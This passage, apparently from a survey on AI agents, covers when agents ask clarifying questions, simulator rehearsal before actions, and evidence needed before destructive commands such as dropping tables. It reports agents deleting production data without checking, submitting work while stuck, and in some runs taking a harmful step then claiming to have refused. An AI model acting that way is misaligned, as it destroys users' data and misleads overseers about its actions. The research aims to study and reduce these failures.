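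The models chose a question from a list. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 98% of the algebra problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words, but in only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems. In the algebra problems and logic puzzles, the missing fact is a premise.

In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange toy blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start. Sometimes the missing detail doesn't affect the shortest plan, so the right choice is "No questions needed". In another test, models could answer "not sure" instead of giving a plan. "Not sure" was correct in 41.8% of cases, but three leading models chose it in only 0.7% to 4.6%.

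Li, Kim and Wang also scored each model on only the problems it could solve when nothing was missing. Most models' scores rose on the planning problems but hardly changed on the logic puzzles, so a model that can solve a complete problem can still fail to identify which fact is missing from an incomplete one. These models date from 2025 or earlier and had no tools for finding the missing fact.

### Agents with somebody to ask

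UnderspecBench recorded how often agents asked, but not how much the answers would have helped. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 500 real reports of software problems. A language model shortened each report, removing details such as error messages. Agents then tried to fix the problem using the full report, the short one, or the short one with access to a simulated user who had read the full report. Asking the user raised the success rate by up to 74% compared with the short report alone. With the user's answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report.

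The researchers had to make asking compulsory for this comparison because agents otherwise hardly ever asked. In a second experiment, asking was optional, and the prompt encouraged it to varying degrees. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 18% of the short reports and asked unnecessary questions on 3% of the full ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on more than 90% of both kinds, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

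Most of the missing details concerned what the person reporting the problem had seen or wanted. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which an agent can find by searching the code. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files these were and then searched for them anyway. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks in which searching can't supply the answer. Each has three to five "blockers", such as a missing value, an ambiguous phrase or two conflicting instructions, so most of the missing facts concern the user's intent. For example, one task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". A simulated colleague supplies the missing fact if the agent asks about the right thing, and otherwise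 replies "irrelevant question".

Even here, agents had to look before they knew what to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. The table counts a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model and type of task | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
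|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The drop is steep partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each of four blockers would ask about all four only 41% of the time. The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing, while Claude sometimes wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

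Newer models still ask few useful questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 44 users, who put 74 web tasks into their own words and sometimes left out requirements. The missing facts were again about what the user wanted. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met an average of 68.9% of requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the users' versions. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

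Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help. Its score fell from 0.434 to 0.421. Better questions could have recovered only part of the loss, because in 59.9% of the cases where the score fell, the agent acted on what the user had said but got it wrong. Unstated requirements alone explained 17.1% of those cases.

### Rewarding well-chosen questions

Trinh and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found. On new tasks, it found more blockers, asked fewer irrelevant questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa. But the simulated colleague's answers were always correct,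 so nothing in the training rewarded the model for doubting them.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model called CLARITI to question a simulated user before another model starts a software repair. CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether its questions avoid repeating what the report already states, fit the particular problem, can be answered by the user, and seek the kinds of information that most affect success. For example, users can answer "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed), but not "What is the middleware execution order?", because it concerns internal state that they don't normally see.

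| Who asks the questions | Repairs that succeeded | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by only three of the 250 reports, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Nearly all the benefit disappeared without the reward for answerable questions. The missing facts mostly concerned what the user had seen or wanted. An agent with access to the code would do better to inspect the program's internal state itself.

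Li, Zhang and colleagues trained one model both to question users and to look things up. Its reward for a question depends on how much the answer raises the probability it gives to the user's true goal, and its reward for a lookup depends on how much the result raises the probability of the correct next action. With this model's help, a small agent's average success on τ-bench rose from 17.4% to 28.2%. The agent's success rate was 25.2% when the model could only question the user and 22.9% when it could only look things up.

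*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one example of how training can lead an agent to ask instead of guess. A user wanted to add a company's stock to a watchlist but didn't name the company. One agent assumed Apple and added it, while an agent trained with the paper's method asked for the name.

### Interruptions, careless answers and absent users

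The simulated users in these experiments answered immediately and never got tired. Real users lose time to each question, and approval fatigue can make them less careful with the next one. An agent can interrupt less often by batching its questions, but some answers quickly become less useful while the agent waits to ask.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by supplying a missing detail at set points during a run. The table gives success rates on one of their benchmarks, where a task counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds:

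| Missing detail | Never supplied | Supplied 10% of the way through | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (intent) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The data source (which object) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

The samples were small, but the results suggest that an agent should ask about the goal almost immediately. HiL-Bench shows that an agent may not know what to ask until it has looked around. Exploring briefly without changing anything, then asking all the questions at once, would fit both findings.

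Some users approve requests without reading them, and a question like "Are you sure?" makes this easy. If the agent instead asks which of two named databases to use, the user can't just answer "yes", though a hurried user could still pick the first one.

During a long unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. The agent can continue with reversible work and leave the rest. In the staging example, it could back up both databases, prepare the commands and put its question at the top of its report. It could also make an assumption and state it clearly, which helps a user correct a travel plan but not recover a deleted database. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that most GPT and Claude models tend to state their assumptions in everyday tasks, while Qwen and Google models more often leave them unstated.

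An agent that can do nothing more without help should stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents tasks with faults in the environment that only outside help could fix. Adding a tool for handing the task to a person cut the share of runs that hit the step limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. But 35.7% of the handover reports only partly described what the agent had done and checked, information the next person would need.

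### Recording an answer as a report

Suppose the user replies, "Clear `staging_old`. The billing service doesn't need it any more." The first sentence states what the user wants, and she is the authority on that. The second is a claim about the environment, and she could be wrong. The agent has observed that she made the claim, not that the claim is true. Its record should keep these apart:

| Entry | Source | Status |
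|---|---|---|
| The user wants `staging_old` cleared | User's message, 14:05 | Instruction |
| The billing service doesn't need `staging_old` | User's message, 14:05 | Reported, not checked |
| The billing service wrote to `staging_old` yesterday | Server log, read at 13:58 | Observed |

The agent can treat the user's claim like any other unreliable observation. Suppose the log entry led it to give a 60% chance that the service still needs the database. Suppose also that users say "it doesn't need it" in 95% of cases where that is true and 40% of cases where it is false. The probability that the service needs the database is then

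(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 39%

The user's answer lowers the probability, but not enough to justify deleting the database without checking the service's configuration. Asking her again would add little, because she would probably repeat the same mistake.

A company could replace these invented percentages with its own users' error rates. Statements about what the user wants can also mislead an agent. When Li, Cao and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask a question about instructions that were already complete, its score on tasks such as booking and ordering fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user added constraints that weren't in the instructions. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a second model checks a simulated client's replies before the coding agent sees them, a check that real users' replies rarely get.

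Answers also go out of date. If the user replies in the afternoon and the agent plans to clear the database at three in the morning, it should read the log again just before clearing it. If another service has started writing to `staging_old` since she replied, she gave permission without knowing about it, and the agent should ask again.

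## Whether rehearsing an action in a simulator reveals hidden state

When nobody is available to answer a question, an agent could rehearse an action before taking it. A language model, acting as a simulator, reads the agent's history and the proposed command and predicts what the environment would return. If the prediction looks bad, the agent doesn't run the command. Rehearsing doesn't change the real system or interrupt anyone.

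*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, a language model receives a description of the current screen, the last few steps, the user's task, the agent's plan and a list of safety rules. It predicts the action's immediate effect and its effect on the rest of the task, and names any rules the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent reads the explanation and proposes a different action. In one example, an agent gets a project running by changing the whole computer's version of Python, which breaks other programs that need the old version. The system scored over 97.6% for safety on two benchmarks, one of which tests only hidden malicious instructions.

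A simulator can predict the Python problem because the danger follows from general knowledge about how computers use Python. A danger that exists on only one machine is much harder to predict.

### A deletion that goes smoothly

Suppose an agent has to free space on a server. It runs a plain `ls` on a folder called `/srv/old` and sees three names: `cache`, `logs` and `uploads`. It plans to empty the last one with this command:

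`rm -r /srv/old/uploads/*`

But `uploads` is a symbolic link, a name that points to another folder. Here it points to the folder where the company's website keeps its customers' photos. The asterisk stands for the files in that folder, so the command would delete the photos.

The simulator has only the text the agent has read, which doesn't mention a link. To predict the result, it has to fill in what `uploads` is, and the most typical answer is an ordinary folder of old files. Since `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, the simulator predicts no output and then an empty folder, so the agent runs the command.

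This correctly predicts what the agent will see. The real command also prints nothing, and the folder then looks empty. A simulator can predict every character on the terminal and still miss the loss of the photos, because the loss doesn't appear there. Running `ls -l` beforehand would have shown the link and where it led.

*SIMMER* (2026) uses the term "latent failure" for a plan that goes wrong even though every step is possible and nothing reports an error. It tests six models' plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and finds that such failures become much less common when the models first simulate the results of their actions. Simulation can reveal that a board is contaminated after a cook cuts raw chicken on it, because the contamination follows from the action, but it would not tell the agent that `uploads` is a link.

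Rehearsal is better suited to bringing out facts the agent has but isn't using than facts it hasn't observed. Before the DataTalks.Club deletion, the agent's history presumably contained the command that unpacked the old state file. A simulator could have predicted from that command that `terraform destroy` would now remove the course platform. The PocketOS agent had apparently read nothing to show that production used the volume it deleted, so a simulator's prediction about that would have been a guess.

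### How much a shared error hides

Let q be the probability that the agent is wrong about some hidden fact its action depends on. Let r be the probability that, when the agent is wrong, the simulator makes the same mistake. A rehearsal can then expose at most this share of all actions:

q(1 − r)

If the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the simulator shares 20% of its errors, rehearsal can expose 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases. If the simulator shares 90% of them, it can expose only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. For 1,000 actions, the numbers are:

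| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions based on a wrong assumption | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that rehearsal can expose | 80 | 10 |
| Errors that stay hidden | 20 | 90 |
| Chance the agent is wrong after a smooth rehearsal | 2.2% | 9.1% |

The last row assumes that the rehearsal raises no false alarms and exposes as many errors as it can. With r at 0.9, a smooth rehearsal lowers the agent's chance of being wrong only from 10% to 9.1%, so it should barely reassure the agent. An agent that takes the rehearsal as proof of safety is worse off than one that never rehearsed and knows it hasn't checked.

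These figures are upper limits. The simulator may be wrong in some other way, or its prediction may be right but look harmless, as with the photos. The agent may also see a bad prediction and continue anyway.

In the assume-or-check rule, rehearsal is a check that catches a fraction d = 1 − r of the wrong assumptions. The directory may hold eight hours of work, so a 2% chance of error gives an expected loss of 576 seconds. With r at 0.9, a rehearsal saves at most 58 of those seconds. That justifies a ten-second rehearsal, but a ten-second look at the directory would usually save far more.

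The values of r here are invented. r should be high when the agent and the simulator are the same model reading the same text, and lower when the simulator has other information. A researcher could estimate r by collecting cases where an agent was wrong about hidden state, giving a simulator the same history, and counting how often the simulator produces the same wrong value.

### Early simulators

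ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to simulate tools such as a bank account or a terminal, so that researchers could test agents without building the tools. GPT-4 started from a written scenario and made up any details it left out. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen. That figure measures how realistic the failures were, but not whether GPT-4 could have predicted the contents of any particular account.

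*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 could predict the next state in 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. GPT-4 received a complete description of the current state, with nothing hidden, and usually the rules as well. When an action changed something, GPT-4 still predicted the new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, fewer than 1% of ten-step predictions would be correct at every step.

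GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the direct effects of an action and up to 49.7% of the changes that followed, such as a cup in the sink filling with water after someone turns on a tap. When it had to handle both kinds of change at once, it more often predicted that the indirectly affected objects would stay the same.

Training has since made small simulators much better. *RLVR-World* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that came close to GPT-4's overall score on the same data. Rewarding correct predictions raised its accuracy by 34.7 points in cases where nothing changed but by only 8.9 points in cases where something did, and it still trailed GPT-4 in the latter.

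### Guessing the state, writing it down or looking it up

Newer simulators cover real software and get their hidden state in different ways. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what an environment returns. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and web search. A prompt can describe the starting state, such as installed packages and free disk space. The models also receive the session history, and they have to guess everything else.

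Zuo and colleagues tested the models on 2,170 real responses. A second language model scored each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger model averaged 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3, and factual accuracy was the lowest of the five scores.

The scoring requires the result of a calculation to match exactly, but content that was already in the environment, such as a file the agent didn't create, only has to be plausible and in the right format. This is fair to the simulator, since no simulator could know which version of a program a particular machine has. However, a typical invented file can score well even if the real file has different contents, such as someone's thesis, so the benchmark can't show how often the simulator is right about unseen state.

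In one task from the same work, rehearsal helped an agent get a mail server to pass messages to a mailing list. After training to predict environments, the agent reasoned that the server would reject an unknown recipient before looking up where to send the message. It changed the right setting and succeeded, while the untrained version kept adjusting the routing until time ran out. Across a set of terminal tasks, 78.3% of the agent's explicit predictions were correct after training, up from 69.9%. More than a fifth were still wrong, though not all of these errors concerned hidden state.

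A simulator doesn't have to guess at hidden state that is written into its specification. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents this way, using a method called "Agent-as-a-World". Each of its 205 scenarios is a text file that describes a simulated iPhone, including settings and rules that the agent can't see at first. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following the file. In an example from *Implicit Intelligence and Agent‑as‑a-World* (Sirdeshmukh, 2025), a user asks the agent to mute the phone during a doctor's appointment. The file contains a nap alarm set for the middle of the appointment, and the phone's Do Not Disturb mode lets alarms through. The agent can find the nap alarm by listing the alarms. A simulator would have been unlikely to invent this alarm if it weren't in the file.

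Sirdeshmukh and Wetter checked the simulator by repeating the same actions, and Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same result 93.3% of the time. The phone is imaginary and only the file defines its state, so a simulator is accurate if it follows the file. Repeatability is only indirect evidence of this, because a simulator could contradict the file in the same way every time.

The best of 16 agents, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The researchers made the scenarios hard by keeping only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Many agents failed because they acted without checking first. When they had to archive old documents, 68% didn't check the files' review status, so they archived some that were waiting for legal review. Giving six of the models more time to think changed their pass rates by between −3.4 and +1.5 points, less than the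 margins of error. Rehearsing an action amounts to more thinking, which apparently didn't make up for the failure to check.

The third way is to let the simulator read the real system. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared systems that nobody can copy or reset. An agent drafts several complete attempts at a task, and a simulator predicts the result of every step. Before each prediction, the simulator can make up to six read-only queries to the real environment, such as opening a file or looking up a database record. It can also run short Python programs, for example to work out exactly how a document would read after an edit. The agent then chooses the most promising attempt.

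They measured how often the chosen attempt succeeded in the real environment. The table gives the results for one small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, choosing among 16 attempts:

| What the simulator works from | Retail customer service | Hardest everyday-app tasks | Office tasks using three apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description in the prompt | 14.0% | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| The same, with the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model as simulator | 62.3% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
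| Queries to the real environment | 79.8% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

Across all the tests, simulators that could query the environment beat those that worked from a description by an average of 40.07 percentage points. They beat the trained simulator by 12.36 points. Success fell when the researchers removed the Python programs, so part of the gain came from those programs.

Li, Inan and colleagues also prove that it helps to choose each query after seeing the last answer. Suppose the decisive fact lies at the end of a chain of D lookups, and each lookup shows which of K places to read next. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most D + 1 reads, while one that must choose all its reads in advance needs a number proportional to Kᴰ. With ten possibilities at each of three steps, that is at most four reads compared with several hundred. The chain in the photo example is short. `ls -l` shows that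 `uploads` is a link, and the website's configuration shows that the site uses the folder it points to.

This is the best evidence that a simulator's main weakness is missing information, though it concerns ordinary tasks rather than destructive mistakes. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from looking, which the agent could have done without a simulator. Rehearsal gives the agent a reason to look at one particular thing, which the simulator needs to finish its prediction.

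None of this work measures r, or how often a simulator is right about a fact that neither it nor the agent has seen:

| Simulator | What supplies the hidden state | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | A written scenario and the model's guesses | Whether people found the failures realistic |
| Wang, Todd and colleagues | Nothing was hidden | Match with the game's true next state |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | A written starting state, if there is one, and the model's guesses | Similarity to real responses, with only plausibility required for existing content |
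| Agent-as-a-World | A written specification | Whether repeated actions gave the same result |
| Li, Inan and colleagues | Queries to the real environment | Success of the chosen attempt on the real task |

### Training agents inside invented worlds

Developers also use simulators to train agents, and an agent trained in tidy simulated worlds might learn to expect real ones to be tidy too. Zuo and colleagues trained an agent in 4,000 simulated workspaces based on a small number of real sessions. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of everyday computer work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. The gains nearly disappeared when a general-purpose model was used as the simulator.

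Some of the data used to train these simulators is cleaner than real-world data. Zuo and colleagues left out recordings of screen-based work in which the environment had failed, for example because of a missing file or a web error. They also left out stretches in which an agent kept retrying after bad output. This keeps the simulator from learning that actions have random effects, but it may also make faults too rare. They did collect unusual errors from public logs, so the simulator had seen some errors.

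A web search experiment shows that training in a simulated world can change how much an agent looks. One agent trained in a fictional world where search results hinted at the answer but never gave it in full. Another trained on a live search engine, where the short summaries in the results often contained the answer. Both initially opened about 2.5 pages per task, but the first learned to open 4.0 and the second only 1.5. After the same amount of training, the first also scored higher on a test with real web searches, 50.3% to 45.6%.

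Here the simulator's invented world was less convenient than the real one, and practicing in it made the agent more thorough. By the same logic, an agent that practices deleting folders in a world where nobody ever needs them should learn to delete them without looking inside. Nobody seems to have tested this with destructive commands, so it is still an inference, as is the effect of clean training containers.

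The search experiment also suggests a remedy: writing difficulties into the simulated world. In another experiment, an agent practiced using office and database tools. After practice with a plain simulator, its score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on one benchmark and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on a second. With instructions that made the simulator return errors, withhold partial results or let some operations fail, the scores rose to 36.1 and 33.8 respectively. The instructions also gave the simulator more detail about what the finished task should look like, so the faults may not account for all of the improvement. A developer could use similar instructions to make other people's work an obstacle to the agent's task, and penalize the agent for damaging it.

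### Rehearsing several worlds, or the worst one

A simulator can generate several worlds instead of one typical world. Suppose each rehearsal has a 10% chance of making `uploads` a link to live data. If the agent runs ten independent rehearsals, the chance that at least one includes the link is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

But the chance is the same 65% when `uploads` is an ordinary folder, because the simulator receives the same text in both cases. A bad rehearsal is therefore no evidence that the link exists. It only gives the agent a possibility to check, which is useful if it hadn't already thought of it.

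Separate rehearsals may also not differ much, because instruction-tuned models often repeat one option when asked to choose evenly among several. Asking once for five different things that `uploads` might be may produce more variety than asking five times what it might be.

Li, Inan and colleagues found that agents completed tasks more often when the simulator made two or four predictions of each step and combined them. Since the simulators could read the real environment, the extra predictions probably helped more by correcting mistakes in reading and reasoning than by exploring different hidden states.

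A developer can also ask the simulator for the worst plausible world. One version of ToolEmu did this by having GPT-4 choose circumstances likely to make the agent fail. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ARTIS* that ordinary language-model simulators often miss rare failures with serious consequences. They trained a simulator on extra examples of actions that cause failures, and found that agents that rehearsed with it became more reliable on tasks with many steps.

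An agent that refused to act whenever it could imagine a plausible bad outcome would do almost nothing. It could instead ask which hidden fact would make the action disastrous and whether a read-only command would reveal it. In the photos example, `uploads` might be a link, and the agent can check in a second with `ls -l`. If no command can reveal the fact, such as whether somebody still needs a folder called `old`, the agent can back up the folder or leave it alone.

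The harness should also label a rehearsal's output as a prediction, or the agent may later mistake it for an observation. Even a rehearsal based on real records can go out of date. Li, Inan and colleagues assume the real system does not change while the simulator reads it, although their method is meant for systems that many people share. If a colleague turns `uploads` into a link after the rehearsal, the agent can find out only by checking again just before the deletion.

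## What would justify confidence about an action's consequences

However much an agent checks, it eventually has to decide whether a command is safe to run. Suppose it is considering whether to drop (permanently delete) a table called `bookings_old` from a company's database. It has searched the code of the website it is working on, found no mention of the table, and concluded that dropping it will harm nothing. The conclusion may be true, but this search alone doesn't justify it.

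### Four conditions

To be confident about an action's consequences, an agent must have searched everything the action can affect. Dropping a database table, for example, affects every program that reads it, on any computer. An agent that has searched all of one project's code has local closed-world knowledge of that code, but the finance department may run a monthly report from a machine the agent has never seen. The database's query log, which records the requests programs send to the database, would cover the finance report too.

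The search must also have been able to detect what matters. A log that goes back two weeks will not show a report that finance ran three weeks ago.

The search must be recent enough. A log that the agent read on Monday won't show a sales dashboard that a colleague built from the table on Wednesday.

Finally, the agent must be right about what the action does. In PostgreSQL, a database program, a plain `DROP TABLE` command fails if a view (a saved query) depends on the table, but adding `CASCADE` deletes the view as well. PostgreSQL keeps no list of the outside programs that use a table, so the absence of an error doesn't show that no program needed the table. The agent also can't count on recovering the table from a replica, a live copy of the database, because the replica normally repeats the deletion.

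An action's effects can also change after an agent has learned them, as when the old state file changed what `terraform destroy` would remove. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which an agent works out which objects switch on a detector, and then the rule changes without warning. The agent has to abandon an explanation that its own experiments had confirmed.

Philosophers have described similar conditions for drawing conclusions from silence. Someone who follows the local news and has heard nothing about a bridge collapse can reasonably conclude that no bridge in the city has collapsed. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on Sanford Goldberg's account, in which this conclusion is reliable if a news source exists that reliably covers such events, has had enough time to report one, and hasn't done so, and if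 the listener would have received any report. The two-week log doesn't meet the time condition, because a monthly report may not have run yet. Goldberg's account doesn't need a condition about an action's effects, because the listener isn't planning to act on the bridge.

### What a clean check is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a check that finds nothing should lower the agent's probability that somebody else uses the table. Let π be that probability before the check, and let d be the probability that the check reveals such use if it exists. Assume that the check never raises a false alarm.

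A clean result can come about in two ways. Either somebody uses the table and the check missed it, which has probability π(1 − d), or nobody uses it, which has probability 1 − π. Together these add up to 1 − πd, so after a clean check the probability that somebody uses the table is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

The table gives the results for π = 0.2, with the expected loss if dropping a table that somebody uses would waste eight hours of work:

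| Chance that the check reveals use (d) | Chance of another user after a clean check | Expected loss from dropping the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5,760 s |
| 0.3 | 14.9% | 4,289 s |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 702 s |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 72 s |

Failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist only to the extent that the check would have found it. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) illustrates this with bear tracks around a cabin. If someone looks at the snow and sees no tracks, a bear is less likely to have visited recently. But if they don't look, or if a friend at the cabin always covers up the tracks, seeing none is not evidence either way. Searching the website's code for signs of the finance report is equally uninformative, because the code would be the same whether or not the report existed.

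If an agent starts with π = 0, the formula gives zero for any check. An agent that has ruled out other users in advance therefore learns nothing from a clean log, however reliable the log is.

An agent can estimate d by multiplying the probabilities of the steps required for it to detect a user. Suppose 95% of possible users connect in a way that the log records, half of those would have sent a query in the past two weeks, and the agent would notice 95% of the entries. Then d is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 45%, and if the agent finds no queries in the log, there is still a 12% chance that somebody uses the table.

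Public health researchers use the same method to decide whether a disease has disappeared. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to wild polio in Nigeria. Doctors detect an infection only if the child develops paralysis (about one in 200 does), somebody reports the case, health workers collect good samples, and a laboratory finds the virus. Combined with wastewater testing, which has its own chain of steps, this surveillance had only a 5–9% chance per month of detecting the virus if it was still circulating at the low level the researchers chose.

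Repeated weak checks can together justify more confidence than any one of them. With a starting probability of 50% and a 7% chance of detection each month, 23 months without a detection leave about a 16% chance that the virus is still present. The researchers' fuller model gave 15%. The virus was still present, though, and was detected again in July 2016 in Borno, a state where conflict had cut off some communities from health services. By August 2020, after four more years without a detection, the estimated chance that the virus was gone had reached 98%.

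An average value of d can hide places where detection is poor. In Borno, the virus had survived where detection was hardest, even though most districts were reporting cases of paralysis well above the target rate. Similarly, an agent's logs may not cover the users it knows least about. Nightingale and colleagues assumed that their two methods worked independently, but they warn that armed conflict could weaken both at once. An agent that searches the same code twice likewise gains very little, because the two searches are not independent.

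To account for the age of a check, the calculation includes the chance that something has changed since. If a clean check leaves a 2.4% chance of another user, and each week brings a 1% chance of a new one, the probability that there is another user is 6.3% after four weeks. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* shows how much the chance of a change can matter. After 22 years of surveillance on an island, the probability that its koalas were free of a bacterium was 96.5% if the bacterium had a 1% chance of arriving each year, but 38.9% if it had a 20% chance. Both figures assume that the bacterium, if present, would infect at least 1% of the animals.

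### Would the agent have believed otherwise?

In 1981 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a related requirement for knowledge, which philosophers call sensitivity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person knows P by some method only if, were P false, they would not believe P by that method. In symbols,

¬P □→ ¬B(P)

where B(P) means that the person believes P, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would be so". To apply the test, we imagine the situation most like the real one in which P is false.

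Suppose an agent searches the website's code, finds nothing, and believes that nobody else uses `bookings_old`. If finance did use the table, the agent would still find nothing in the code and hold the same belief. The code search therefore can't give the agent knowledge by Nozick's standard, even if the table has no other users. A log covering two months would meet the standard, because the agent would have seen any queries from finance.

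Sensitivity and d can differ because Nozick's condition concerns only the most similar situation in which P is false, while d averages over all the ways P could be false. For example, the two-month log might reliably record reads by finance, the most likely user, but miss an auditor who reads the table once a year.

Most philosophers doubt that all knowledge requires sensitivity. *Précis on Knowing and Checking* (Melchior, 2022) reviews the standard objections, including one about conclusions drawn from past experience. In an example from Ernest Sosa, a man drops a bag of trash down the chute in his building and later believes that it is in the basement. Intuitively, he knows this. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would still believe it was there, so his belief isn't sensitive.

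Another objection is that, if knowledge requires sensitivity, an agent can know something without knowing what follows from it. An agent may know that a database is a test copy, because it would have seen different settings if the database were live. It follows that the database is not a live one perfectly disguised as a test copy, but the agent's belief in that conclusion isn't sensitive, because a perfect disguise would fool it. Wolff (1998), in *Philosophical Explanations*, notes an even odder result, that a person could know "p and q" without knowing q. Nozick's condition also doesn't work for mathematical truths, since no possible situation makes them false.

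Many philosophers now prefer a condition called safety, which requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. Safety explains what is wrong in Bertrand Russell's example of someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. The person's belief is true but unsafe, because the same method would have produced a false one a minute later.

Melchior argues that sensitivity is essential to *checking*, even if knowledge doesn't require it. A method that would indicate P whether or not P is true cannot check P. An agent may reasonably believe from experience that a folder called `node_modules` is disposable, much as the man believes that his trash is in the basement. But it should report this as an assumption, because it hasn't checked the folder. After reading the log, it can report that no program queried the table in the past two months, which is a narrower claim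 than "nobody needs this table".

### Testing agents with paired environments

A researcher can adapt the earlier disk-space experiment to test for sensitivity, using two copies of a company's system that differ only in one hidden fact and its visible sign. In one copy, finance uses `bookings_old` and the query log contains its requests. In the other, nobody uses the table and those entries are missing. The score is

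share of runs that drop the unused table − share of runs that drop the table in use

An agent that drops the table in 90% of runs in both copies scores zero, as does one that never drops it. An agent that drops the unused table in 90% of runs and the other table in 5% scores 85 points. The researcher would also need a control in which the log contains a harmless entry, such as the agent's own query from the day before. Otherwise, an agent that stops whenever it sees the table's name would score as well as one that works out who is using it.

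*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair is safe to complete, and the other has a single change to the request, the tools or the environment that makes completing it wrong. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first version and either declines the second or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

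The 17 models passed an average of 45.7% of the pairs, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were no more likely to correctly decline a task that would change something (58.5%) than one that only required a report (61.8%).

In 97 of the pairs, the agent could discover the problem only by using its tools. These pairs are the most similar to finding a hidden user. In 74% of the cases where the agent failed to decline these tasks, it had already seen the decisive result.

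Liu and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent avoided the harmful step but didn't explain that it had stopped, which happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined. In 19.7% of those runs the agent took the harmful step, and in 2.6% it took the step and then told the user that it had refused. The problems agents had to discover also included broken tools and contradictory documents, so the results don't show how well agents notice other people's use of a database.

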